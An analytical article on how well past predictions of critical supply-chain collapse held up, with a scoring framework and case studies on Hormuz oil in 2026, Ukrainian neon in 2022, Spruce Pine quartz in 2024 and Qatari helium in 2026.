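# How well past predictions of critical supply chain collapse have held up

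## What a prediction of supply collapse claims and how to score it

A prediction of supply collapse is a forecast that an industry or a whole economy will stop because it can no longer get an essential input. Forecasters usually make one when most of the supply of something passes through a chokepoint, which is a single country, firm, site or route. They did so for rare earth metals in 2010, for neon gas in 2022 and for crude oil in the spring of 2026, after the war between Iran and the United States and Israel had all but closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf. In late March 2026 the Australian bank Macquarie warned that oil might reach a record $200 a barrel if the war lasted until June with the strait shut, according to *Brace for $200 Oil if War Lasts Until June, Macquarie Warns* in Transport Topics. The strait stayed largely shut until the middle of June,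 but futures in Brent crude, the benchmark for world oil, never settled above $118.35 a barrel in the year to 23 October, according to Dow Jones' *Front Month ICE Brent Crude Rose 6.24% This Week* (2026).

Macquarie gave 60 percent odds to a war that finished by the end of March and 40 percent to a longer war. The likelier scenario failed, but scoring the forecast as simply wrong would overlook how much closer the other came to events. EIA's *Petroleum markets responded to disruptions in the Middle East* (2026) records that the United States and Iran signed their memorandum on reopening the strait only on 17 June. Although ceasefires had interrupted the fighting by then, the bank's analysts had underestimated how long the closure would last. They had also overestimated its effect on the price.

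### Four claims that can fail separately

Any prediction of supply collapse contains four claims.

1. The trigger happens. The trigger is the event that the forecast starts from, such as an embargo, a war, a fire or a closed strait.
2. The net loss is of a given size. Net loss is the part of supply still missing after other producers have used their spare capacity and some of the blocked goods have leaked out or taken another route.
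3. A named industry stops.
4. The stop lasts a given time.

Forecasters often state only one or two of these claims and leave the reader to supply the rest. They can also be wrong about two claims in opposite directions. In April 2026 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) assumed that the conflict would not last beyond that month and expected Brent to peak at $115 in the second quarter. The conflict outlasted April by weeks, which should have pushed the price above the forecast. Instead, the price for prompt delivery averaged roughly $103 over the quarter (about $117 in April, $107 in May and $85 in June), based on the monthly changes in EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) for July. Anyone who checked only the price would have seen a modest overestimate and missed the larger error about how long the conflict would last.

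Each claim also depends on the ones before it, because a stoppage needs a loss and a loss needs a trigger. If a forecaster thinks each claim is 70 percent likely, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent. But an industry that depends on a dozen chokepoints has a dozen ways to stop, so a low probability for one chokepoint doesn't prove that the industry is safe.

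### How large the loss is, and how long users can bear it

The number in most warnings is the headline share, meaning the share of world supply that comes from the failed source. It is easy to find but nearly always overstates the disruption. The invented example below shows by how much.

Glassmakers use 50 tonnes of a powder each month, and swimming-pool owners use another 50. A plant that makes 60 of those 100 tonnes catches fire, so the headline share is 60 percent. But one of its production lines survives and still makes 10 tonnes a month, and rival plants have enough idle capacity to make another 15, so the net loss is 60 − 10 − 15 = 35 tonnes, or 35 percent.

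Two lengths of time then decide whether anybody runs short. Stock cover is how long users could run at normal use on what they already hold; say it is two months here, or 200 tonnes. Time to replace is how long it takes to bring in another source, a substitute or a redesigned product. Because the other plants are still delivering, the stocks have to fill only the gap, and they last for

stock cover ÷ net loss = 2 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 5.7 months.

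Users run short only if replacing the lost supply takes longer than the stocks last. If a new supplier needs four months, the stocks fall from 200 tonnes to 60 and the furnaces keep running. A forecaster who put the headline share of 60% into the same formula would get 2 ÷ 0.6, or 3.3 months, and would wrongly predict a shortage.

If the new supplier needs nine months, there is a gap of more than three months at the end. Its effects depend on allocation, in which suppliers ration what they have by giving each customer a set share of its usual order. With 65 tonnes available, they might give everyone 65 percent, which leaves the glassmakers with 32.5 tonnes when they need 50. Or they might fill the glassmakers' orders in full and leave the pool owners 15 tonnes. The net loss is the same in both cases, but glassmaking suffers only in the first.

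The formula assumes that users hold their stocks evenly, but a glassmaker with only one week's supply would run short in just under three weeks. It also leaves out hoarding, which would bring the shortage forward, and cuts in use when the price rises, which would delay it.

Oil in 2026 had the same gap between the headline loss and the net loss. According to Macquarie, about 15 million barrels of crude and 5 million of refined products crossed the strait each day before the war, some 19 percent of world use in 2025. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) for November estimates that Middle Eastern producers, lacking a way to ship their crude, had cut output by 10.9 million barrels a day at the worst point, in May, and by 2.5 million in October, or about 10 percent and 2 percent of world use. These cuts are only a rough measure of the net loss because they leave out refined products and anything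 that producers elsewhere added. Part of the difference between the prewar flow and the cuts went through pipelines that avoid the strait. Part went on tankers that crossed it at night with their location systems off and transferred their cargo to other ships outside, a practice that Ship & Bunker's *Investors Break Oil Gains Pattern As Glut Signs Persist* (2026) describes.

The time needed to replace lost supply also depends on how much was lost. In March 2026 the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie noted that members of the International Energy Agency, mostly oil-importing countries, held stocks equal to 90 days of their imports. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Wood Mackenzie*, the firm also estimated that drillers in the mainland United States could add a few hundred thousand barrels a day within three to six months. That would replace only a few percent of the loss, which Wood Mackenzie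 put at 15 million barrels a day. A forecast based on the time to the first new delivery will be too optimistic if the industry needs most of its old supply back.

### The outcome scale

Writers use "collapse", "crisis" and "shortage" to mean different things, so every case here is graded on the same scale from 0 to 4. The right-hand column shows how the scale applies to the powder.

| Level | What followed the trigger | The powder plant |
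|---|---|---|
| 0 | No shortage reached users | Glassmakers draw on stocks and notice little |
| 1 | Prices rose but output held | The powder triples in price and the furnaces stay lit |
| 2 | Suppliers rationed and low-priority users lost out, while the named industry kept producing | Pool owners go without and glassmakers get their full orders |
| 3 | The named industry lost output for weeks or more | Furnaces go cold for three months |
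| 4 | A lasting industry-wide or economy-wide halt | Glassmaking stops everywhere, with no date for a restart |

The grade reflects the effect on the industry that the forecaster named. If the warning was about glass, the level 2 case is still a 2 even if it bankrupted a pool-cleaning firm. Choosing between 3 and 4 takes some judgement because "lasting" has no natural cut-off.

A high price alone does not count as a high level. Oil at $200 would be level 1 if every industry that needed oil paid the price and kept producing. Forecasters who name such a price usually have a stoppage in mind. Macquarie's analysts wrote that prices would have to rise far enough to destroy a historically large amount of demand, which means that some users would have had to stop. But they did not say who would stop or for how long, which is what the scale measures.

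### Forecasts that nobody can score

In the second week of March 2026, Wood Mackenzie published *Boiling a frog*, a commentary that contains a sentence of each kind. Flowers, Gelder and colleagues answered the question of how much higher Brent could go with "Certainly over US$150/bbl in the coming weeks". They also called $200 "not outside the realms of possibility in 2026".

The forecast of $150 was testable, and it failed, because both the spot and futures prices of oil stayed under $150 that spring. The futures price is for delivery a month or more ahead, while the spot price, Dated Brent, is for cargoes about to load. Early in April, the spot price was more than $25 above the futures price (EIA, *Brent crude oil spot prices surge past futures price in April*, 2026). Dated Brent set a record of $144.42 on 7 April (S&P Global, *Atlantic physical crude dynamics following Dated Brent's all-time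 high*, 2026), and futures touched $126.41 during trading on 30 April (Liu, Yang and Ziady, *Oil briefly touches $126, its highest price in four years*, 2026). A forecast of $140 would have been right for the spot price and wrong for futures, so the forecasters would have needed to say which they meant.

No oil price could have proved the remark about $200 wrong. Even if oil had stayed at $70 all year, $200 would still have been possible in March. Predictions that use "could" or "may" also fit every outcome. "At risk" usually describes exposure, the amount that passes through the chokepoint. It therefore repeats the headline share and doesn't measure what users will lose.

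Vague warnings can still be useful. An airline that hears of a small chance of $200 oil may sensibly buy some protection without waiting for certainty, but it needs a number to know how small the chance is. Macquarie did give numbers. One outcome cannot refute a 40 percent forecast, but a long run of such forecasts can show whether the forecaster's odds are any good, because about four in ten should come true.

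A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. JPT's *Prolonged Strait of Hormuz Crisis May Send Oil Near $200/bbl* reported that in May 2026 Wood Mackenzie projected Brent at almost $200 and a global recession if the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed to the end of the year and the ceasefire broke down. New strikes followed in July, but tanker traffic through the strait had picked up in June, and by November Gulf oil exports were running above 80 percent of their pre-war level, according to Pan (2026), in *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount*. Because the strait did not stay closed, the projected price and recession count as untested, neither hits nor misses.

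### Which forecasts belong in the count

All of these are disruption forecasts, the only kind counted here. They predict that something will cut users off from an input that still exists. A depletion forecast predicts that the resource itself will run out because mines or wells are emptying faster than anyone finds new ones. The two get confused because both predict a shortage, but they need different evidence. A depletion forecast depends on reserves, discoveries and decades of consumption, and it has no trigger or date when normal supply returns. The Gulf in 2026 was a disruption. The oil stayed in the ground while the wells stood idle, and EIA expects most production outside Iran to be back at its pre-war average by the end of June 2027. Supply can be badly disrupted while a resource is plentiful and stay reliable for years while it dwindles, so past failures of depletion forecasts are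 little help in predicting the next embargo.

Counting past cases gives a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of similar cases, called the reference class. If 20 plants that each made most of the world's supply of some input closed without warning, and the downstream industry lost weeks of output in 3 of those cases, the base rate for level 3 or worse is 3 in 20, or 15 percent. That is a sensible starting point when another such plant closes. If 5 of the 20 industries held less than a month's stock, and 2 of those 5 lost weeks of output, the base rate for thinly stocked industries is 40 percent. The narrower class fits a thinly stocked industry better but has fewer cases. No formula determines which class to use, and the choice can introduce biases, which are discussed later with the count.

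Forecasters more often reason from a single precedent. On 2 March 2026 Hydrocarbon Engineering quoted Alan Gelder of Wood Mackenzie, who considered the 1970s oil embargo the nearest analogue. The embargo had raised the price of oil to about $12 a barrel, which he put at only $90 in 2026 money, and he thought passing that level looked very achievable. Brent was above $100 on 9 March, so he was right. A single precedent can show that an outcome is possible but not how often similar events end that way, because a base rate calculated from one case can only be 0 or 100 percent.

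Each case below ends with its level and a verdict on each of the four claims: held, failed, untested, or too vague to score. In the powder example, a trade journalist might have written on the day of the fire that the plant was gone, that the world would lose 60 percent of its powder, and that glassmakers would shut their furnaces for half a year. The powder cost three times as much until the new supplier arrived after four months, which is level 1. The trigger claim mostly held, though one line survived. The net loss claim failed because the loss was 35 percent, not 60, and the claim that the furnaces would shut also failed. The claim that the shutdown would last half a year is untested because the furnaces never shut.

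## Stocks and second sources: neon in 2022 and quartz in 2024

Stocks absorb a supply loss first, because users can draw on them the day deliveries stop. How long they last depends on how much each user holds, which companies seldom disclose. The size of these stocks became important for neon, a gas that chipmakers need for their lasers, after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and the two Ukrainian companies that purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon shut down.

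### Why chipmakers needed Ukrainian neon

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, much of it deep ultraviolet light from excimer lasers. *Why there's a neon shortage* (Jones, 2022) explains that an electrical discharge through argon and fluorine creates a short-lived molecule, which breaks up and gives off light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Neon makes up more than 95 percent of the gas, as an inert carrier. Impurities build up inside the laser, so operators replace the gas after a few weeks and, unless they recycle it, release the old gas into the air. Helium is no substitute because it makes the laser perform much worse, according to *Rare Gases (Krypton, Neon, Xenon)* (2022), a briefing from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC).

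Neon makes up 0.0018 percent of the air. Producers in any country could extract it by cooling air until it liquefies and separating the gases by their boiling points. But the concentration is so low that recovering neon is profitable only at very large plants, those that make more than about 1,000 tonnes of oxygen a day, and most of these serve steelworks. A second plant then purifies the crude neon. Equipment, which takes time to build, therefore limits the supply of neon, whereas the location of ore may limit the supply of a metal.

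Ukraine had the equipment because Soviet planners in the 1980s expected to need neon for laser weapons against missiles and satellites, and fitted the larger air separation plants to collect it, according to Elsner (2018), *Edelgase*, a study for the German Mineral Resources Agency. After the Soviet Union broke up, the world produced 500 to 600 million litres of crude neon a year and used about 300 million, so between 1990 and 2012 producers released most of it into the air. Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odessa built their business on purifying this cheap by-product, some of it from Russian steelworks, to the grade that lasers need, and few companies elsewhere had much reason to compete.

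### The forecasts of February and March 2022

Ten days before the invasion, Fortune (2022) reported that experts thought a war unlikely to stop global chip production. Forecasts became gloomier once the plants closed. On 11 March, a Reuters report carried by the South African site TechCentral put the two companies' share of the world's semiconductor-grade neon at 45 to 54 percent. In it, Angelo Zino, an analyst at the research firm CFRA, warned of an "inability to manufacture the end product for many key customers" if stocks ran out by April and chipmakers had no orders secured in other regions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Crisis in Ukraine Spells More Trouble for Semiconductor Supply* was less guarded and predicted shock waves through carmaking, consumer electronics and household appliances.

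Estimates of neon stocks varied widely. Deutsche Bank put them at three to four weeks on average, according to Tom's Hardware. Metal News' *The conflict between Russia and Ukraine leads to the shortage* (2022) reported that Mark Thirsk of the consultancy Linx thought most chipmakers held six weeks to three months' worth, and the whole chain, including the gas suppliers, about six months' worth. JRC found press figures ranging from one month to twelve. The highest estimate of stocks was therefore more than ten times the lowest, compared with 1.2 times for the share of neon supply lost, which was the figure that made the headlines.

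### One, three and six months of stock

The table applies the bridging rule from the powder example, which divides stock cover by net loss. It uses a loss of 50 percent, about the middle of the Reuters range, and counts from the day of the invasion. It compares the result with the time producers elsewhere would need to start and ramp up neon output, which Richard Barnett of Supplyframe, a market intelligence company, told Reuters would be nine months to two years.

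| Stock cover | Stocks run out | If new supply takes nine months | If it takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | After 2 months, late April 2022 | 7 months short | 22 months short |
| 3 months | After 6 months, late August 2022 | 3 months short | 18 months short |
| 6 months | After 12 months, late February 2023 | 3 months to spare | 12 months short |

Chipmakers needed 4.5 months of stock to last until the earliest new supply (0.5 × 9) and 12 months to last until the latest. Most estimates for individual companies were lower. Each chipmaker also has to test a new source for purity and quality, which takes 3 to 18 months according to *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors* (DeCarlo and Goodman, 2022), a briefing by two analysts at the US International Trade Commission. It was therefore reasonable, on the evidence available in March 2022, to expect a shortage in the second half of the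 year.

The weak point of that forecast was the 50 percent, a headline share. If users cut their normal use by a quarter, or find that much elsewhere, the gap shrinks from 50 percent to 25 percent, and three months of stock last a year instead of six months.

### What filled the gap

South Korea, home of the chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix, is the best place to check because it publishes customs figures for neon alone. In 2021 it bought 60 percent of its imported neon from China, 23 percent from Ukraine and 5.2 percent from Russia, according to Abachy, so losing both Ukraine and Russia would have left a gap of about 28 percent. *POSCO Achieves Localization of Production Facilities and Technology for Semiconductor Rare Gas*, in The Asia Business Daily, describes how the steelmaker POSCO and the gas company TEMC spent about two years, from the end of 2019, developing a Korean source of neon.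 It was ready just as the war began. JRC put its capacity at 22,000 cubic metres a year, or 16 percent of Korean demand. At full output it would have cut the gap to about 12 percent, and a three-month stock would have covered that gap for about two years.

The POSCO plant took as long to build as Barnett's slower estimate implied, and it helped in 2022 only because work had started before the neon was needed. The plants that companies planned after the invasion came far too late to help. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, wanted neon made in Taiwan within three to five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to Build Neon Supply Chain After Russia Decimated Global Supply*. The Japanese government approved a plant by JFE Steel and Tokyo Gas Chemicals in July 2023, with first deliveries due in April 2027, according to the industry ministry's outline, *供給確保計画の概要* (METI, 2023).

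Until then China was the main second source. It had produced about 30 percent of the world's neon before the war, according to Pan's *War in Ukraine inflates price of neon for chip-making*. In 2022 it supplied 80 to 100 percent of Korea's imported rare gases, according to *Semiconductor “cold wave” and the impact of localization in South Korea*, a Korean report from early 2023 that a gas vendor reposted. SK hynix met about 40 percent of its neon needs from domestic supply that year, according to the same report.

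The switch was expensive for buyers. In China, the price of neon rose from about 1,600 yuan a cubic metre in late February 2022 to 16,000 in March. Korean importers paid $122,000 a tonne in January and $2.9 million in June. By early 2023 they were paying $53,700, less than half the price before the invasion.

Chipmakers could afford neon even at its peak price. Stacy Rasgon of the broker Bernstein valued the chip industry's neon use at about $100 million a year, against industry revenue of more than $500 billion. Paying twenty times as much for a full year would have cost about 0.4 percent of revenue. The industry actually spent less than that in 2022, roughly $1 billion on neon, krypton and xenon together, according to gasworld's *The outlook for electronic speciality gases in 2023* (2023).

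None of these accounts mentions a chip plant that stopped for lack of neon. Chipmakers slowed production at the end of 2022, but gasworld attributes that to a worsening outlook for demand. The slowdown also made the neon last longer. When the price of neon fell, the Korean trade paper TheElec reported that Samsung and SK hynix were running their plants at lower rates and using less gas. If the chip boom of 2021 had continued, chipmakers would have drawn down their stocks faster.

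### The scare of 2014 to 2016

The industry had been through a neon shortage before. A long glut ended in July 2014, after several old air separation plants had closed and fighting in eastern Ukraine had shut another that supplied 8 percent of the world's crude neon. According to Elsner's figures, output had fallen to 415 million litres by 2015 while demand had risen to 477 million, partly because users had begun to build stocks. The average value of Ukraine's rare gas exports rose from $51 a cubic metre in 2014 to $174 in 2015. In September 2015 the gas consultant Richard Betzendahl said of the neon market that "what goes up must come down", and by 2017 the average export value had fallen to $67.

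Several of the measures that helped in 2022 date from those years. Makers of excimer lasers changed their software and began to collect, clean and reuse the gas, which cut the neon a laser needed by 25 to 70 percent. SPIE's *Noble gases and the shock of war* (2023) lists the same range among the responses to the 2022 invasion, but Elsner had already published it in 2018. Newer lithography machines recycled enough to cut consumption by over 90 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine Halts Output of Neon Gas, Chip Production at Risk* (2022). Linde, an industrial gas company, put $250 million into a neon plant in Texas, and Chinese steelworks added capacity. Ukraine's share of the chipmakers' supply fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

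In 2014, when Ukraine supplied 70 percent of neon, three months of stock would have lasted little more than four months if that supply had stopped. By 2022 Ukraine's share had fallen, and the same stock would have lasted six months. Users who had bought recycling equipment also got more out of each delivery. The 2014 scare had prompted some of the preparation that made later warnings look wrong, which makes failed predictions harder to count.

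Neon in 2022 was level 1 because the price soared but chip output held. One could argue for level 2, since some suppliers could take no new customers, but the record doesn't show which users went without. The trigger claim held, and the Ukrainian plants were still closed a year later, which was longer than many expected. The claim about net loss failed in Korea, where even the headline share was nearer 28 percent than 50, and nobody measured net loss worldwide. The stoppage that MIT Sloan Management Review expected did not happen. Zino's version is untested because chipmakers did have other suppliers. Claims about how long a stoppage would last are also untested.

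### Quartz from Spruce Pine

Two and a half years later a storm closed both producers of high-purity quartz in Spruce Pine, a town of about 2,200 people in the mountains of North Carolina. Wafer makers melt silicon in quartz crucibles, and most of the quartz for them comes from Spruce Pine. It has to be extremely pure because impurities would pass into the silicon. TechInsights, a company that analyses the chip industry, noted that Africa, Brazil and Russia also have deposits, but none that match Spruce Pine's in purity and capacity. Synthetic quartz had not reached the necessary scale.

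Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, the two producers, stopped work on 26 September 2024 as Hurricane Helene approached. Five days later, Associated Press' *North Carolina town that produces quartz needed for tech products is devastated* (2024) reported no reopening date in sight. The technology site Wccftech wrote that the town could severely disrupt the global chip industry. For *WE’VE GOT A LOT OF PEOPLE KILLED HERE*, Hunterbrook reporters visited both quarries on 2 October and found no production. They warned that prices could rise across most of the technology sector if the shortage outlasted the stockpiles.

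The companies that held the stocks were calmer. TSMC, Infineon, Samsung and SK hynix all expected no disruption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chipmakers aren’t worried about U.S. quartz mine closures due to Hurricane Helene*. On 2 October The Quartz Corp (2024) said that the damage was mostly to ancillary units and that it was confident it could avoid any break in supply. Two days later Sibelco reported minor damage and no harm to its finished stock, according to Mining Weekly's *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal*. On 10 October, two weeks after the shutdown, Sibelco said it had restarted production and shipments. The Quartz Corp also began a phased restart and expected to be back to normal within weeks.

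Such statements deserve some suspicion, since suppliers have reason to reassure their customers, but the arithmetic supports them here. In the worst case, a wafer maker bought all of its quartz from Spruce Pine. If nothing left the town for two weeks and deliveries then recovered evenly over four more, that wafer maker would have missed two weeks' supply during the stop and another two during the recovery. One month of stock would have covered the whole shortfall.

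For the same reason, the case is weak evidence of how well stocks would cover a serious loss at Spruce Pine. Stocks have to last until production is restored or replaced, and here repairs took two weeks. If the flood had wrecked the processing plants, users would have had to wait for a rebuilt plant or make do with inferior quartz, and a month of stock would have been of little use.

Quartz in 2024 was level 0, since no shortage reached wafer makers or chipmakers. The trigger claim held, though only for about two weeks. The net loss claim is too vague to score because nobody put a figure on it, and Wccftech's "potential" is also too vague. Hunterbrook's warning is untested because the stockpiles outlasted the outage, and no forecaster gave a definite length for the stoppage.

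### Where stocks fail

In a long outage, stocks are the first safeguard to fail. Covering a two-year outage with a net loss of 50 percent takes a twelve-month supply. Few chipmakers had that much neon, although they could have afforded it, and choosing to hold so little was risky. By Rasgon's figure, a year's neon for the entire industry cost about $100 million before the war, plus storage. JRC notes that earlier rare gas shortages had not lasted more than two years.

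Some users also run out before the average. JRC points out that smaller companies hold less stock, and Daito Medical Gas, a Japanese dealer, had no reserves left within weeks of the invasion. Users also differ in how much they depend on the disrupted supply. Up to 90 percent of US neon imports came from Ukraine, while ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, reportedly got only 20 percent of its neon from Ukraine and Russia together. If two companies lost 90 and 20 percent of their supply and each held three months of stock, the first would run out after 3.3 months and the second after fifteen.

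Panic buying makes a shortage worse just when stocks should ease it. A chipmaker that wants to raise its stock from three months' supply to six within a quarter has to order twice what it uses. Korean chipmakers bought in bulk in 2022 to build up their inventory, according to TheElec.

In July 2022, DeCarlo, Goodman and Riker estimated in *A PE Model of Neon Exports from Ukraine* that the price of neon would rise by 195 percent if Ukraine's exports fell by 70 percent. They assumed that total demand would stay at its 2021 level and that producers outside Ukraine would supply about 0.49 percent more for each 1 percent rise in price, a response they calculated from the 2014 scare. Their equation gives a rise of about 310 percent, to about four times the starting price, if exports stopped altogether. But Korea's average import price for neon in the first eight months of 2022 was more than 32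 times that of 2021.

The two prices are not quite comparable, because the model uses the average value of Ukraine's exports, which include krypton and xenon. But that can hardly explain so large a difference. More likely, the model did not account for buyers who wanted more neon than they used. It underestimated the price rise, even though forecasts that chip plants would stop were too pessimistic.

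Some inputs don't keep well enough for stocks to help much: liquid helium stays cold in its shipping containers for 45 days at most.

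## Rationing by use: helium from 2006 to 2026

Liquid helium boils off within weeks, so a chipmaker cannot store a year's supply at the factory, as it could have with neon. When deliveries fall short, the outcome depends mostly on which customers the gas companies serve first. They have had to make that choice in five shortages since 2006. The latest began in March 2026, when Iranian attacks stopped production in Qatar, the source of about 30 percent of the world's helium.

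### Why helium is hard to store and replace

Helium forms underground as radioactive elements decay, and some of it collects in the same rock as natural gas. Gas companies separate it by cooling the gas until the other components turn liquid. Since helium is a by-product, a high helium price gives them little reason to pump more gas. In Qatar, two of the three helium plants extract it from the waste gas of liquefied natural gas (LNG) plants, according to Scientific American's *The AI boom is dangerously dependent on helium*. If LNG tankers can't leave through the Strait of Hormuz, the storage tanks fill up, the LNG plants shut down and helium production stops with them.

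Suppliers ship most helium as a liquid close to absolute zero, in containers that hold 11,000 gallons (about 42,000 litres). Liquid nitrogen in the insulation absorbs heat on the journey, as Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* explains, but once the nitrogen has gone, the helium warms up, turns back into gas and escapes through pressure valves. *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (Chan, 2026) put the time before this happens at 35 to 48 days. The world has only about 2,000 of these containers, and each costs about $1 million.

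Helium keeps much longer as a gas than as a liquid, though some always leaks through the seals. Gas also takes up far more room, so the big stores are underground salt caverns. Petroni and Orru, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, count three large sites, in Texas, Germany and Russia. According to Lichtenberg's *The AI economy runs on helium* (2026), the cavern Linde opened in Texas in 2025 can hold more than 85 million cubic metres, about half of what the world uses in a year. Before a chip plant in Taiwan can use that helium, someone has to liquefy it, find an empty container and ship it across the Pacific.

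Chipmakers use about a quarter of the world's helium, more than any other industry. They need it most for etching, the step that removes material from a silicon wafer to form the circuit. A wafer may be etched hundreds of times, always at a tightly controlled temperature, so the plant blows helium over its back to carry the heat away. Helium also carries reactive chemicals when chipmakers deposit thin films, and it reveals leaks in vacuum chambers because its atoms slip through holes too small for other gases. Hospitals need liquid helium to keep the superconducting magnets in MRI scanners cold.

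Argon and nitrogen are cheaper than helium but would slow chip etching, and chipmakers would need months to test any new gas. "If there are less expensive alternatives, they've gone to them already," Mike Corbett of Linx Consulting told Scientific American. Neon might cost 10,000 times as much as helium, according to the physicist Moses Chan in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Owners of superconducting magnets can, in practice, either recycle the helium or buy a different machine.

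### Four shortages and a forecast of exhaustion

Phil Kornbluth, a consultant who follows the helium market, dates the earlier shortages to 2006–7, 2011–13, 2018–20 and 2022. Physics Today's *Helium users are at the mercy of suppliers* (2019) reported that physicists had to shut down superconducting magnets during the 2018–20 shortage, which can permanently ruin the magnets.

The fourth shortage had several causes at once. A leak closed the US government's helium plant in Texas, a fire and then an explosion stopped a new Russian plant at Amur, and two Qatari plants were down for maintenance. Four of the five major suppliers declared force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a company from delivering because of events beyond its control. They cut deliveries to between 45 and 60 percent of contracted amounts, according to Physics Today's *Helium is again in short supply* (2022). Buyers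 without contracts had the hardest time, and the spot price, which applies to one-off purchases, doubled within months.

The effect on each user depended on its supplier and equipment. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's deliveries fell from an average of 2,400 litres a month to 940, and it switched off two of its 28 magnet instruments. Northwestern University could buy only 45 percent of its usual amount from the same supplier, but its recovery system captured about 70 percent of the helium it used, and it had built up a stock of around 5,000 litres.

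In 2010, between the first and second of those shortages, Robert Richardson, a physicist who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on superfluid helium, forecast that the world would run out of helium within decades. This is a depletion forecast, so it is not counted here, and estimates of the remaining helium are evidence against it. Chan cites the US Geological Survey for 8.5 billion cubic metres of recoverable helium in the United States and 31.3 billion elsewhere. At the 2025 output of about 184 million cubic metres, that would last 216 years, or about 84 years if use grew by 2 percent annually. Most of it is still in gas fields and will be usable only if the companies that drain those fields choose to capture it. The 2022 shortage resulted from a leak, a fire and maintenance, not from depletion.

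### From 30 percent to the net loss

QatarEnergy, the state gas company, halted production at its Ras Laffan complex on 2 March 2026 and declared force majeure two days later. Further strikes on 18 and 19 March caused damage that the company expected would take years to repair and would cut its yearly helium exports by 14 percent. All of Qatar's helium, about 30 percent of world supply, was unavailable while the plants and the strait were shut, but the lasting loss was 14 percent of that, or about 4 percent of world supply. Many warnings confused the two losses.

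Kornbluth set the larger loss against a glut. Before the war, producers could supply about 15 percent more than the market wanted, so he told Scientific American that the net loss would be around 15 percent:

headline share − prior surplus = 30 − 15 = 15 percent.

Lichtenberg's figures give a worse result. He reported demand of about 170 million cubic metres in 2025 and supply of 184 million, a surplus of 14 million, or 8 percent. Without Qatar's 30 percent, supply falls by 55 million to 129 million, which is 24 percent short of demand. Kornbluth's surplus would be consistent with the same demand if the world's plants could have made about 200 million cubic metres. He may have included idle capacity at plants such as Amur, where sanctions and technical trouble have kept output below its potential.

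Neither figure accounts for helium from the caverns, which would reduce the loss, or the shortage of containers, which made it worse at first. About 200 containers, a tenth of the world's fleet, were stuck in the Middle East, so Kornbluth expected the first months to be the tightest, until gas companies had moved containers to places where they could fill them. In Axios' *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies* (7 April 2026), he estimated that other sources could eventually make up more than half of the loss.

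The glut was partly luck. Burgess's *Plentiful helium supply has changed market* described gas companies struggling with expensive long-term contracts they had signed during the 2022 shortage, before prices fell. If Qatar's helium supply had stopped in early 2022, when suppliers were already sending some customers less than half their orders, there would have been no surplus to offset the loss.

The United States had also given up its own buffer. Its government began selling a strategic helium stockpile in Texas in the late 1990s, and in 2013 Congress ordered the rest privatized. According to St. John (2026), in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, the industrial gas company Messer completed its purchase of the system in 2024. Two years before the sale, the federal reserve still held 57 million cubic metres, and the plant there usually released about 14 million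 a year from the reservoir. At that rate, a reserve kept for emergencies could have covered half of Kornbluth's net loss of about 28 million a year for four years. The helium was still there after the sale, but the government no longer had a say in who gets it. A bill in the House of Representatives would have required the new owner to keep supplying federally funded researchers, but Physics Today described it in 2022 as unlikely to advance on its own.

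It was harder to judge how long the chipmakers' own stocks would last. Richard Brook of the consultancy Garrison Ventures thought they could store about six weeks' worth, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Korean companies had reportedly secured enough to last until at least June. According to SupplyChainBrain's *War Shortage of Helium Looms for Hi-Tech Manufacturers, Others*, Moody's suspected that such figures included helium that suppliers had promised but not yet delivered, because liquid helium keeps for only 45 days. Such promises offer little protection if the supplier declares force majeure. The short shelf life limits the size of a stock, but a plant that uses its oldest helium first and still receives 85 percent of its deliveries could make six weeks' stock last 40 weeks (6 ÷ 0.15).

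### The forecasts of March and June

SK Hynix, the Korean memory-chip maker, gave the firmest assurance, telling Reuters in early March that there was "almost no chance that the company will be affected" and citing diverse suppliers and sufficient inventory. Like the quartz producers in 2024, it had an interest in playing down the risk.

Later that month, forecasts became gloomier. Cameron Johnson of the consultancy Tidal Wave Solutions said at a trade fair in Shanghai that chipmakers might slow production or ultimately shut it down, which would affect cars and smartphones (Baptista, 2026, *Helium shortage has started impacting tech supply chains, execs say*). Tom's Hardware wrote that chip plants were "weeks away from feeling it". Both pointed to a real danger, but "might" and "feeling it" are so vague that they would fit almost any outcome.

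TechInsights took the opposite view at the end of March. Hutcheson (2026), in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect*, predicted that the cutoff would most likely be "a nothing burger for semiconductor sales" in 2026. He based this on the nine major disasters in the chip industry's history, one of which had removed half the world's capacity for a packaging material. None led to a collapse in sales. Over the twelve months after each disaster, sales averaged slightly above their five-year moving average, as did the number of chips sold.

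This is better evidence than a single precedent, but nine cases are few. If each disaster had carried a 28 percent risk of a collapse, the industry would have avoided one in all nine about one time in twenty. Sales are also an imperfect measure of output because higher prices can hide lost production, and demand for AI chips was soaring that year. Hutcheson credited the skill of the industry's supply chain managers, but helium's low price explains the outcome as much as their skill does. According to Corbett, helium makes up less than 1 percent of the cost of a processed wafer.

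Kara (2026), in *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility*, wrote on 9 June that East Asian chip plants had almost used up their safety stocks of 60 to 90 days. This is plausible for a plant that had not replaced its Qatari helium. Korea had bought 64.7 percent of its helium from Qatar, so at that share a 60-day stock would have lasted about 93 days (60 ÷ 0.647), from 2 March until early June. A 90-day stock would have lasted until the middle of July.

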